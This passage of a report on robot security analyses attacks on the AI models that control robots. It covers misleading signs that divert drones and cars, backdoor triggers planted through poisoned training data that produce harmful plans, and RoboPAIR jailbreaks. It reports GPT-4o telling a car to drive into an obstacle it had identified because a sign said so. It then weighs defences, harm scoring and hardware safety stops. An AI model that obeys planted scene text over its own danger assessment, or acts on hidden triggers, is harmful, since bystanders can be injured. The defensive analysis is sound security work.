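| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than the other model when there was no sign, but many more when there was one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at reading, which suggests that a more capable model can be easier to deceive in this way. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

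The robotic-car figures measure the model's decisions on photographs, not collisions. The team came closest to a complete attack in a flight simulator, where a false sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

Wording mattered more than appearance, but both contributed. In the roof task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours 25.5%, and a good phrase in optimised colours 72.8%. A person can read the sign, but its colours come from a search against the model, so CHAI also borrows from the first mechanism. Signs in Chinese, Spanish, and mixed Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand them.

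GPT-4o's explanations are the most worrying part of the results because they show the model giving a sign more weight than a danger it had identified. In the robotic-car test, it wrote that the car could collide with the obstacle if it moved forward, but still instructed the car to go because the sign suggested that this was safe.

Some of these signs were false statements rather than commands. In the police-car task, the attacker labelled an ordinary car as a police car, and the rooftop sign made a false claim about safety. A defence that checks only for commands would miss both.

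### The flyer and the robot dog

In 2026, the security company VicOne demonstrated the same idea at CYBERSEC, a security conference in Taiwan. According to iThome's 12 June report, *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, VicOne had trained a robot dog's vision-language-action model to respond to two pictures. When the dog saw a boxer, it took up a fighting stance, and when it saw a smiling woman, it drew a heart with its front legs. When a researcher held a conference flyer with enlarged words about combat and hostility in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch.

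This is vivid but weak evidence. VicOne has a commercial interest in the result and had already taught the robot to punch, and iThome doesn't report the number of trials. The flyer was also in front of the picture, so the dog may have responded partly to losing sight of the woman. A second flyer with the same layout and harmless text would have shown whether it did. Burbano and colleagues' experiments are a much better reason to take the threat seriously because they include many repetitions and a condition without the attack.

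### Planted triggers

Some attacks look like adversarial inputs but depend on something the attacker did earlier. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on robots that send their tasks to a language model on a server and get back a list of steps. Each robot adapts the shared model to its own work by adding a short set of learned numbers to every request. The attacker corrupts these numbers, without changing the server's model, by supplying the training data or doing the training, and including examples in which a rare word leads to a harmful plan.

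In tests on seven language models, a trigger word produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without the trigger word, the plans were correct at least 99.4% of the time, so an ordinary acceptance test would not reveal the problem. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers asked a robot to serve an apple and included the trigger word. The robot put the apple on a board, picked up a toy knife and brought it down on a toy hand. Koetsier (2026) reports the demonstration in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, but the robot was an arm on a wheeled base, not a humanoid.

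MuTRAP is not perception-based manipulation, because the attacker must first tamper with part of the robot's model, whereas perception-based manipulation needs no access to the robot's software. MuTRAP's trigger also arrives in the text of the task, so the robot's senses play no part in setting it off. *TrapVLA* (2026) belongs in the same category as MuTRAP, since it uses planted text triggers to make a real robot arm fail in ways the attacker chooses, without changing what the cameras see.

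A backdoor triggered by something the robot sees is a harder case. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the attacker altered five of the 50 training demonstrations. The arm then sorted screws and packed parts normally, but dropped what it was carrying when a particular common workshop object came into view. The camera works correctly throughout, so the attack looks just like an adversarial input.

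Trying the object on an untouched copy of the model shows whether the attack relies on a planted trigger. A CHAI sign or an optimised patch would have the same effect on that copy, because it exploits something the model learned from untampered training. The workshop object wouldn't, so it too is a planted trigger. Liu and colleagues' survey also files such attacks under the supply chain. The distinction matters because the owner can remove a planted trigger by going back to clean training data, but can't remove the weakness that a sign or patch exploits that way.

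### Users who talk a robot into harm

In 2024, Robey and colleagues used a program called RoboPAIR to search for wordings that would get a robot's language model to accept a harmful task. Gong and colleagues report that it worked on robots including a wheeled Jackal and a Unitree Go2. The user gives the task through the intended channel, and the model interprets it correctly but fails to refuse. This makes the attack misuse by an operator, or a hijack if the user had no right to operate the robot, rather than perception-based manipulation.

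Liu and colleagues caution that counting every request the model doesn't refuse as a success overstates how often such attacks work. The robot does harm only if the model accepts the request, turns it into a workable plan and controls a body able to carry it out. Many requests fail at the later stages because an object is out of reach or a collision check stops the robot.

A robot hears its owner and passers-by through the same microphone, which makes a user's commands hard to separate from other speech around the robot. The distinction depends on whether the speaker has the right to give the robot tasks. A robot that obeys a stranger in the street has heard the words correctly but wrongly treated them as authoritative, as a drone does when it follows a false sign. DARKNAVY's voice takeover in Shanghai began this way, but it ended with root access, after which the attacker controlled the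 software directly.

### Defences and their limits

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, together with the correct movement for each. The model learns to ignore the patches in that data. But the attacker can search for a new pattern that works against the retrained model, so the developer has to keep generating new attacks during training. Signs are even harder to defend against this way, because the same message can be worded in many ways and in many languages. Burbano and colleagues left adversarial training for future work, so its value against CHAI is unknown.

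Some patches make the model see a phantom arm. The robot can check for this by comparing the arm's position in the image with the readings from its own joints, which the patch can't change. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* builds a defence on this comparison. An attacker who knows about the check could search for patches that work without creating a phantom arm, and the check doesn't help against attacks that use a sign.

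The more natural defence against malicious signs is for the robot to accept tasks only from an authenticated user and treat all other words as descriptions of the world. This could work well in a home or a closed warehouse, where the owner can list everyone entitled to give orders. Burbano and colleagues object that no such list exists for a public street or a disaster zone, where a robot may have to follow directions from strangers. Removing all text from the camera image would stop the attack but would also remove the real signs.

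When a separate planner writes out a task list, a program can inspect the list and check where each goal came from. A vision-language-action model may go from picture to movement without producing a readable plan, so a developer can train it to treat scene text only as description but has no obvious place to enforce that rule. Even a robot that never takes orders from scene text can be misled by a false description, such as the label on the ordinary car, because a robot searching for a police car has to read labels.

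The third defence checks each action before the robot carries it out. A separate program, which doesn't read signs, compares the proposed movement with measurements. In the robotic-car test, a distance sensor and a rule against driving into nearby objects would have blocked the attacker's command, whatever the model concluded from the sign. This is the strongest of the three defences against collisions because the attacker also has to defeat a second system that works differently. Limits on force and speed work the same way.

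However, the checker can only reject actions that break a rule it can test. It would not catch a robot picking up a watch instead of a toy bee, or following the wrong car, because these actions are as safe as the correct ones. If an attack makes the arm freeze, there is no movement to check. The checker also has to finish before the movement is due, which rules out slow, careful reasoning about every step.

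### Real signs and false ones

A robot that works among people has to obey some signs from strangers. A self-driving car, for example, is also dangerous if it ignores a road worker who directs traffic with a hand-held sign, and Burbano and colleagues mention self-driving cars that struggle with such workers.

Because false signs are rare, a filter meant to detect them can reject far more genuine signs than false ones. If, hypothetically, one sign in 10,000 is false, and a filter catches 95% of false signs but wrongly rejects 1% of genuine ones, the robot ignores about 105 genuine signs for every false one it catches. A robot with this filter would probably be less safe than one without it, unless attacks became common or the filter became far more accurate.

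A better approach is to let a sign make the robot more careful but never less. A stranger's sign could then make a robot stop, slow down or keep off a path, but could not make it ignore an obstacle its sensors had found or treat an unsafe roof as safe. This rule would have defeated the signs used against the robotic car and the landing drone. In a factory or on a pavement, the unnecessary stops it allows are mostly a nuisance.

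The rule has two gaps. Anyone can still stop the robot with a false sign, much as a jammer can stop one that has a watchdog. Some genuine signs also relax a restriction, for instance when a road worker waves traffic into the opposite lane. Before following such a sign, the robot has to wait for confirmation from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a remote operator or a register of current roadworks.

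Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot must check whether an instruction suits its situation and mission. That is the right aim, but the model that read the sign can't be relied on alone to check this, because GPT-4o identified the risk of a crash but still told the car to drive on.

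## Harm from unauthorised motion compared with informational harm

Many of the attacks described so far can both move a robot and expose data. For example, the access that let Makris drive Yarbo mowers also gave him their owners' Wi-Fi passwords. Informational harm is harm done by disclosing, altering or withholding data, without physical contact. The worst that unauthorised motion can do to one person is more serious than the worst informational harm, and people who work on robot security tend to assume that motion is worse in general. But it is less clear which is worse when an attack has many victims, and so far attackers have done far more informational harm.

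### Three reasons to think motion is worse

The case for treating motion as worse has three premises:

- Nobody can undo a bodily injury.
- An injury can happen faster than a person can respond.
- The victim may be a bystander who never accepted the risk.

Nobody can recall leaked data, but the harm isn't always permanent. A bank can replace a stolen card number. Fingerprints can't be replaced, and in 2015 the US government's personnel office admitted that intruders had taken those of 5.6 million people. Physical harm also varies, since most bruises heal and death is permanent. Permanence therefore doesn't make either kind of harm worse than the other. A death is worse than a stolen fingerprint because it is more severe.

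A moving robot can hit someone before they have time to react. A robot dog at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in half a second, and people often need about a second to react to something unexpected. Someone who copies a customer database also acts before the victims can respond, and may do it to millions of people at once. But victims of data theft often have time to change a password or warn their bank before anyone misuses the data, whereas a collision does its harm on contact. Slow robots are easier to avoid. Most people can step away from a mower moving at 1 metre per second, though a toddler might not.

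Bystanders can also suffer informational harm. A visitor filmed by a robot vacuum in someone else's home never accepted that risk, and neither did patients whose hospital loses its computers. In June 2024, criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and stole patient data, which they published online. The trust that runs King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors. By the definition above, all of this was informational harm, even though it contributed to a death, because the attackers had no physical contact with anyone.

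### What energy leaves out

The usual way to put a number on a robot's danger is its kinetic energy:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 50 kg robot dog moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy. Sabouri compares this to a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres and considers it enough to cause severe injury, which is plausible. Sabouri also likens the consequences to those of self-driving cars, but this goes too far because a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules, more than 600 times as much.

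Energy is also a poor way to compare one robot with another:

| Robot | Energy | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg robot dog at 3 m/s | 225 J | How much of it goes into the person |
| 90 kg mower at 1 m/s | 45 J | The blades, and the mower's weight on someone underneath |
| 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m | About 240 J | What it lands on |
| 2 kg window cleaner that falls 10 m | About 196 J | Who is below |

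The mower has a fifth of the robot dog's energy, but it would do more harm to a person underneath it. The humanoid and the window cleaner have no kinetic energy until they start to fall. Their energy comes from their height, so it is calculated as $mgh$, where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. An attacker can release it just by switching off the motors. The 240 joules is close to the most that a humanoid of this size can release by falling over, because its centre of mass is only about 0.7 metres above the floor.

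Only part of a moving robot's energy goes into deforming the person's body and the robot. If the person is free to move and the two don't bounce apart, the energy of deformation is

$$E_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_p}{m_r + m_p}$$

where $m_r$ is the robot's mass and $m_p$ the person's. For the 50 kg robot dog and a 75 kg adult, $\mu$ is 30 kg and the energy is 135 joules. The other 90 joules stay in their motion as the robot pushes the person along. If the person is standing against a wall, nearly all of the 225 joules goes into the collision.

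### Contact limits for robots that work beside people

Factory standards such as ISO/TS 15066, an international specification from 2016, directly limit the force and pressure of contact, in its case for 29 places on the body. The limits mark the point where contact starts to hurt, well below the point of serious injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's accident insurers, describes some of the research behind the limits, including a search of injury data and a study with the University of Mainz that mapped pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against the body.

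The specification sets separate force limits for clamping and bumping. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots explains in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* that squeezing can do significant damage to a trapped hand, while people can tolerate a much harder knock. For most of the body, the bump limit is twice the clamping limit. The chest limits are 140 newtons for clamping and 280 for a bump, and the thigh limits are 220 and 440.

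A force of 140 newtons is the weight of about 14 kg. The mower had almost no kinetic energy when it pinned Hollister, but it weighs about 90 kg, so it exceeded the limit if more than about a sixth of its weight was on his chest.

For a bump, the specification treats the part of the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. The peak force is then

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$$

With a thigh stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and the same $\mu$ of 30 kg, the robot dog hits with about 3,700 newtons at 3 metres per second. This is more than eight times the limit and fits Sabouri's estimate of over 3,000 newtons for robot dogs. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to move at no more than 0.36 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace. The spring model isn't reliable at such high forces, and padding would reduce them, but neither a better model nor padding would bring the force within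 the limit. A heavy robot dog at working speed therefore has to avoid hitting people at all, and an attacker who controls its steering or deceives its sensors can stop it from doing so.

Force limits can also make a robot seem safer than it is. Nelson Shea asks whether a robot with limited force is still acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes tests that cover the robot, its tool and the workpiece together. This is the sensible approach, although it only covers the tools and movements the owner has planned for.

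The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added these requirements to the standard's second part. Inmotion's *Cobot Safety* reports that contact testing is now part of the core standard and that the limits haven't changed. They may change later, because work on a new edition of the thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The standard is for industrial robots, so a maker of home humanoids or mowers can't rely on it to show that its product is safe.

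### What a Unitree G1 sends out

A robot can also cause informational harm while standing still. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined what Unitree's G1 humanoid sends over the internet. The robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting. In a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, it sent a report every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which of its programs were running.

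Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that this may break European privacy law, which requires a lawful basis for collecting personal data and an explanation to the people concerned. That depends on whether the reports contain personal data, and joint temperatures mostly aren't personal data. The case would be much stronger if the robot sent out sound or pictures. The G1 has programs that capture both, without showing people nearby that the microphones are on, and software for streaming video to a cloud service. But the researchers concede that their limited inspection couldn't confirm that the robot was sending out any sound or pictures. Their summary describes continuous export of data from many kinds of sensor, which goes beyond their evidence.

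A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, but the researchers measured about 1.03 million bits per second on the connection that carries the reports. That is over 8,000 times as much and would be enough for compressed video, but it could also be the peak rate of a short burst. A longer recording that counts the total data sent by each program would show which explanation is right.

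A more certain risk is on the local network, where the robot's internal sensor messages travel unencrypted. Anyone connected to the right part of that network can collect sound, video and lidar scans by listening to its traffic, without the maker's involvement.

The robot's outside connections also carry data in both directions. According to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the program behind one of them handles software updates and receives commands. Whoever controls the server at the other end may therefore be able to learn about the robot and also change how it moves.

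In a second experiment, the team used the G1 as a base for attacks on other computers. They installed an AI hacking agent, made by Mayoral-Vilches's company Alias Robotics, on the robot's processor. The agent mapped the robot's connections and tried to log in to Unitree's message broker anonymously, but the broker rejected the attempt. The agent then prepared to log in with the robot's own credentials, but the team did not carry out the login for ethical reasons.

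The experiment shows that a humanoid can host an attacker's software inside a network where it is a trusted device. It doesn't show a successful break-in, and a compromised laptop could have done the same work. A robot could also walk into radio range of equipment that isn't connected to the internet, a risk the researchers warn of but don't report testing.

### Possible, demonstrated and recorded harm

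Much of the disagreement about how dangerous these attacks are comes from mixing up what could happen, what researchers have shown and what attackers have done:

| | Unauthorised motion | Informational harm |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Starting a mower's blades with someone underneath | Sending a G1's camera pictures abroad |
| Demonstrated | Driving a mower onto a volunteer | Access to video and home maps from thousands of vacuums |
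| Recorded | Strangers chasing a dog with a vacuum | Strangers using a vacuum's speaker to shout abuse |

There is no well-documented case of an attacker injuring someone through a robot, though incident databases can suggest otherwise. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* classes Makris's demonstration as an incident and lists physical injury among the harms. According to its AI-generated summary, he nearly ran over the reporter. The mower did roll onto the reporter, Hollister, but he had volunteered. Using such entries to estimate how often attackers hurt people would mean counting a test as an attack.

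The best recorded cases of physical damage by software come from outside robotics. In early 2000, Vitek Boden sent false radio commands to sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, on at least 46 occasions. He had worked for the company that installed the pumps' radio controls and had failed to get a job with the council. Pumps stopped and alarms failed to reach the control centre, which engineers at first blamed on faulty equipment. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Police caught Boden with a laptop and radio equipment in his car, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

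This attack worked like a teleoperation hijack, though the machine was not a robot. Stuxnet, a worm that security companies identified in 2010, was closer to a firmware exploit. It reached the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and changed the centrifuges' speed until some failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also infected around 100,000 computers, but nearly all were physically unharmed because it acted only where it found the specific equipment it targeted.

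Neither attack is known to have injured anyone. Both required unusual knowledge of one installation, which helps to explain why such cases are rare and data theft is common. Mass-produced robots could make such attacks more common, because an attacker who buys one G1 can practise on it for months, and what works on that robot will probably work on others with the same firmware.

### How severity scores treat injury

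Security teams often use scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which flaws to fix first. FIRST, the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS, specifies version 4.0 in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). The base score, from 0 to 10, depends on how an attacker gets in and on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other systems.

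Injury isn't part of the base score, but two optional entries can record it. Whoever publishes the flaw can add a note that it endangers people, which doesn't affect the score. The owner of the affected system can also change the score by entering "Safety" as the flaw's effect beyond the system. FIRST reserves this entry for flaws that could predictably cause major injuries or death.

INCIBE gave base scores of 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7 to the three July 2026 flaws in the Vision 60 robot dog. It recorded no effect beyond the robot for any of them, although one lets a stranger on the robot's Wi-Fi steer it. The base score has no field for injury, so the omission isn't INCIBE's mistake.

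An owner can rescore that flaw, CVE-2026-12989. CVSS sorts a flaw's properties into groups, each with two or more levels, and assigns a score to every combination of levels. Debian's *constants4.py*, a file from a scoring program, lists all these scores, and the published combination scores 8.7. If the owner enters "Safety" for the effect of false commands, the group for effects beyond the robot goes from its lowest level to its highest, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, and the score rises to 9.8.

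CVSS then subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst one with the same combination. This flaw is five steps milder out of a possible six, and the gap to the next level down is 0.4 points. Averaged over the five groups that have a lower level, this gives

$$9.8 - \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{5}{6}\times 0.4\right) \approx 9.7$$

The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), an alternative to CVSS, builds injury into its base score. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, started from the previous version of CVSS and added a term for safety:

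$$\text{Impact} = 6.42\,\big[\,1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A) + 1.2H\,\big]$$

Here $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and $H$ is 0.35 for danger to people, 0.15 for danger to the surroundings and 0 for neither. Danger to people therefore adds 2.7 points. For the Vision 60 flaw, all three losses are 0.56, and ease of attack adds 3.1 points. The total is 9.0 without the safety term and 11.7 with it, but RVSS caps the score at 10.

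| How the Vision 60 flaw is scored | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS, as INCIBE published it | 8.7 | High |
| CVSS, with the optional safety note | 8.7 | High |
| CVSS, with injury from false commands | 9.7 | Critical |
| CVSS, with injury from false commands or loss of control | 9.8 | Critical |
| RVSS, without danger to people | 9.0 | Critical |
| RVSS, with danger to people | 10 | Critical |

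The change from High to Critical matters more than the extra point, because many organisations set repair deadlines by the rating. It also separates the flaw from purely informational ones. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, also scores 8.7 under version 4.0, according to Invicti's *CVSS 4.0 is here. Will it make vulnerability scores more useful?*. The equal scores are partly justified, because anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed, while the Vision 60 attacker has to be on the robot's Wi-Fi. But they don't show that only the Vision 60 flaw can knock a person over.

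RVSS includes injury in its scores but distinguishes poorly between robots near the top of the scale. In one worked example, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues score a flaw in the VGo, a slow telepresence robot that they consider little danger to anyone, at 10. The Vision 60 gets the same score, because even the smaller allowance for danger to the surroundings takes the VGo past the maximum. RVSS also lowers the score for a flaw in some toy-like robots from 9.1 to 7.7, mainly because it treats those robots as harder to reach.

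CVSS is right to score the risk of injury by where the robot works, since the same flaw is more dangerous in a hospital corridor than in a fenced yard. But few owners will calculate this score, and a family with a robot mower certainly won't. Anyone who publishes a robot flaw should at least fill in the safety note, which takes almost no effort.

Published scores also leave out how many devices an attacker can reach. CVSS has optional notes on whether an attack can be automated and how much an attacker gains from one attack, but neither changes the score. The score most people see therefore omits the main reason to worry about unauthorised motion and the main reason to worry about informational attacks.

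### Which harm is worse, and in what respect

| Dimension | Which is worse | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Severity for one person | Motion | It can kill directly, while informational attacks rarely contribute to a death |
| Reversibility | Neither | Both range from temporary to permanent |
| Number affected | Informational | One copied database can expose millions |
| Speed | Motion | Victims of a collision have no time to limit the damage |
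| Ease of attribution | Mixed | Motion is easier to notice but easier to mistake for a fault |

A flaw in a maker's cloud service can let an attacker control many robots at once, but the number of people they could injure is still much smaller than the number a data breach can affect. Someone who controlled all 11,000 or so Yarbo mowers could hurt only people near one of them. If one mower in a hundred had a person within reach, about 110 people could be hurt. This would be a catastrophe, but a data breach can easily affect 10,000 times as many.

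Whether the larger number of victims makes the breach worse is partly a moral question. If a million people each lose an hour to a breach, the total is about 114 years, longer than almost anyone lives. Someone who adds up harms will conclude that such a breach can be as bad as a death. Many philosophers reject this addition and hold that no number of lost hours outweighs a life. On their view, the severity of the worst injury matters more than the number of victims.

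Attribution involves noticing the harm, recognising it as an attack and finding the attacker. People notice immediately when a robot hits someone, but they may blame a malfunction, as the engineers in Maroochy did at first. A data theft can go unnoticed for months, but once the data is for sale, it is clear that someone took it. How hard it is to find the attacker depends mostly on the kind of access. Boden had to be within radio range and had the equipment in his car, whereas an attacker using a maker's cloud service can be in another country, whether they want to steal data or move a robot.

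Which harm is greater also depends on the robot. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy and can hardly hurt anyone unless they trip over it, so its camera and microphone are the greater danger. The greater danger from a robotic mower is its blades.

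## Limiting a robot's motion after its computer or senses are compromised

A safety function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, is the part of a machine meant to prevent injury. Designers usually expect parts to break by accident and one at a time. An attacker can choose which parts fail and make several fail together, so a safety function protects people during an attack only if it doesn't depend on a component the attacker controls.

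If $D$ is the set of components the function needs and $C$ is the set the attacker controls, the condition is

$$D \cap C = \varnothing$$

which means that the two sets have nothing in common. It is easy to leave something out of $D$. The set includes the sensors the function reads, the program that decides when to act and the connection to the motors, but also anything that can change the function's settings or release it afterwards. Raven II's safety controller, for example, was separate from the main computer but relied on the main software to detect unsafe commands, so malicious code could get past it.

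### Four designs against three attacks

| Design | Hijacked link | Root access | Deceived sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop that cuts motor power by wire | Works for someone at the robot | Works if software can't release it | Works if someone notices the problem |
| Stop sent as a software message | Fails if the attacker can block it | Fails | Works if the operator notices the problem |
| Separate controller that caps speed and force | Works, but the robot can still go the wrong way | Works if the main computer can't change the limits | Works if the limits are fixed |
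| Filter that checks commands against the surroundings | Works only against some commands | Fails | Fails if the attacker corrupts its picture of the scene |

In a typical wired stop, current flows through the button and holds a power switch closed. Pressing the button or cutting the wire breaks the circuit, so the switch springs open and the motors lose power. No software is involved, so a hijacker or an intruder with root access can't prevent the stop.

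A red button can also just send a signal to the robot's computer, leaving software to control the response. If Makris is right that a remote command releases the stop on Yarbo's mower, that button depends at least partly on software. A tester can check any robot for this weakness by pressing the button and then trying to move the robot with root access. Even a properly wired stop is useless to someone who can't reach it, such as a person pinned under the machine.

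The STOP button in Spot's tablet app works from a distance because it sends a software message, but that message needs a working link. On the Vision 60, the flaw that lets an attacker lock out the operator's controller would also block any stop command from that controller. Authentication prevents forged messages but can't get a genuine one through a jammed link, so the robot also needs a watchdog that stops it when the link is lost. Neither measure protects against an attacker with root access, who can change the program that obeys the message.

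A safety controller is a small second computer that measures joint speeds and motor currents, and slows or stops the motors if any measurement exceeds its limit. It doesn't need to plan movements or understand a scene, so its software can be simple enough to check thoroughly. A hijacker can still steer the robot, but only within those limits.

To be separate from the main computer, the controller needs its own connections to the sensors and must check the signature on its own updates. If it gets its joint readings from the main computer, an attacker with root access to that computer can supply false ones. If the main computer can install new software on the controller, root access may also be enough to remove the limits.

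Fixed limits on a robot's motion don't depend on a camera or lidar, so a false sign can't raise them. But some factory robots move fast when nobody is near and slow down when a scanner detects a person. If an attacker hides the person from the scanner, the robot keeps its higher speed limit.

A fixed limit makes a robot slow. A 50 kg robot dog would have to stay below about 0.36 metres per second to meet the factory limit for a bump against the thigh. Legged robots also have to move their feet faster than their bodies. In a trot, each foot is on the ground about half the time, so it has to travel forward at an average of twice the body's speed while in the air. A low cap on joint speed could keep the robot from putting out a foot quickly enough to catch itself.

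### A command filter on a humanoid

A filter can be more selective than a speed limit because it accounts for what is around the robot. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built for a Unitree G1 that operates wall-mounted switches. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset moves the robot's arms. The filter keeps a tool on the robot's right wrist away from the walls and the neighbouring switch, but lets it touch the switch the operator has selected.

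Before work begins, the robot stands still for 30 seconds while its head camera records about 900 colour and depth images. A person marks the cabinets, handles and walls in the picture. The software fits a flat plane to the front of each cabinet and each piece of wall, and turns these into boxes. It leaves out the box for the selected switch and treats the others as forbidden.

About 50 times a second, the filter predicts how the operator's next command would change the gap between the tool and each box. Let $h$ be that gap minus a safety margin of 5 cm. The filter requires

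$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1 - 0.35)\,h$$

Suppose the tool is 10 cm from a box, so $h$ is 5 cm. The next command can reduce $h$ by at most 35%, or 1.75 cm, and each later command by at most 35% of what remains. After ten commands, which take a fifth of a second, $h$ could be as small as 0.07 cm, but not zero. If a command breaks this rule, the filter looks for the nearest command that doesn't. If the operator keeps steering toward the boundary, the arm returns to its starting position and waits for the operator to recalibrate and restart it.

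The team ran 12 rounds, six from each of two standing positions, using switches that carried no current. In each round, the operator used the selected switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The robot operated the selected switch in 10 rounds and never touched the other by accident. In the two rounds that failed, the operator had changed the selected switch, and the new one was apparently out of the arm's reach.

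The arm retreated automatically in 11 rounds. In the remaining round, the tool moved past the edge of a forbidden box and the filter could no longer compute a safe command. The arm froze for 61 seconds, until the operator told it to go back.

These results show that the filter can work, but 12 rounds are too few to show how reliable it is. If accidental contact happened in 22% of rounds on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 12. The team compared runs with and without the filter only in simulation, where the robot pressed a button with its finger. It completed all nine runs safely with the filter and five of nine without it. But the simulated filter had extra rules about which finger could touch the button and how it could move, and the team hasn't tested these rules on the physical robot.

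Liu, Hou and colleagues designed the filter for imprecise operators and did not test it against an attack. It would stop a hijacker who imitates the headset from moving the robot towards the protected switch. But the operator's controls also set which switch is protected. A hijacker with access to all the controls could pause the robot, move the protection to the other switch, recalibrate, and then operate the switch that had been protected.

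An attacker with root access can bypass the filter more directly. The filter is a program that checks commands before sending them on to the robot, so it doesn't check commands the attacker sends from a later point. Laflamme gained root access to a version of the same humanoid.

The filter also relies on perception, because everything it forbids comes from those 30 seconds of camera images. The software discards stray depth readings, which removes random noise, but an attacker who shifts all the readings in the same direction moves the fitted plane. The front of each cabinet box has 2 cm of padding in addition to the 5 cm margin, so if the camera placed the cabinet more than 7 cm too far away, the tool could touch it while the model still showed a safe gap. The person who marks the image would probably notice a missing cabinet, but might not notice one that was 8 cm out of place.

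After those 30 seconds, the model is fixed and the filter uses only the joint readings. Deceiving the camera then has no effect on the filter, but the filter also can't detect later changes. If a technician reaches between the tool and the switch, no box protects the technician's hand. If a hijacker makes the robot take a small step, the boxes may no longer match the positions of the real cabinets.

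In simulation, the team moved the panel without updating the filter's model. The robot still pressed the button after a 3 cm shift but missed it after a 5-degree rotation, and it caused no forbidden contact in either case. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker could choose a more harmful error. A filter that updated its model continuously would detect the technician's hand, but an attacker would then have the whole job, instead of 30 seconds, to deceive the camera.

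### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The filter can freeze the G1's arms because a separate program keeps the legs balanced. An emergency stop also has to deal with the legs, which fold without power. A humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres up reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds if its knees give way completely. If it topples like a rigid post from a 5-degree lean, it takes about a second. Someone standing next to it has little time to get clear in either case.

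Machine designers distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first. Cutting power immediately is fairly safe for robot arms because they usually have brakes that lock the joints when power fails. Brakes help a legged robot less in mid-stride, because it falls over with its legs locked.

A controlled descent, in which the robot sits, kneels or lies down before the power goes off, needs several things to keep working during the attack:

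- motor power for another second or two;
- readings of the joints, and usually the body's tilt, that the attacker can't falsify;
- a program that controls the descent and that the attacker can't change;
- a timer that cuts the power at the end, whether or not the descent has succeeded.

This makes the descent more vulnerable than a wired stop, which needs none of them. If the ordinary walking software controls the descent, an attacker with root access can disable it or make it do something else. A safer design runs the descent program on the separate safety controller, with its own tilt sensor.

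A simpler descent uses only the damping term of the joint controller, $-K_d\,\dot{q}$, so the legs fold slowly instead of going limp. If $n$ joints carry a robot of mass $m$, and the body sinks by $r$ metres for each radian a joint turns, the body settles at a speed of about

$$v = \frac{m g r^2}{n K_d}$$

With assumed values of 15 kg, four knees, $r$ of 0.15 metres and $K_d$ of 2, the body sinks at about 0.4 metres per second, compared with 2.4 metres per second at the end of a free fall from 0.3 metres. This method needs only the speed of each joint, but it doesn't work unless the robot's feet are under its body. It wouldn't stop a robot dog from tipping down a staircase or a humanoid from toppling forwards.

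The safest way to stop a robot therefore depends on what the attacker has compromised. If the attacker has hijacked only the link, the robot's own software is intact and it can descend normally. If the attacker has root access and the robot has no independent descent program, the only option is to cut the power. The robot will then fall, but that may be less dangerous than leaving an attacker in control of a moving machine near people.

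### Which defences are ready

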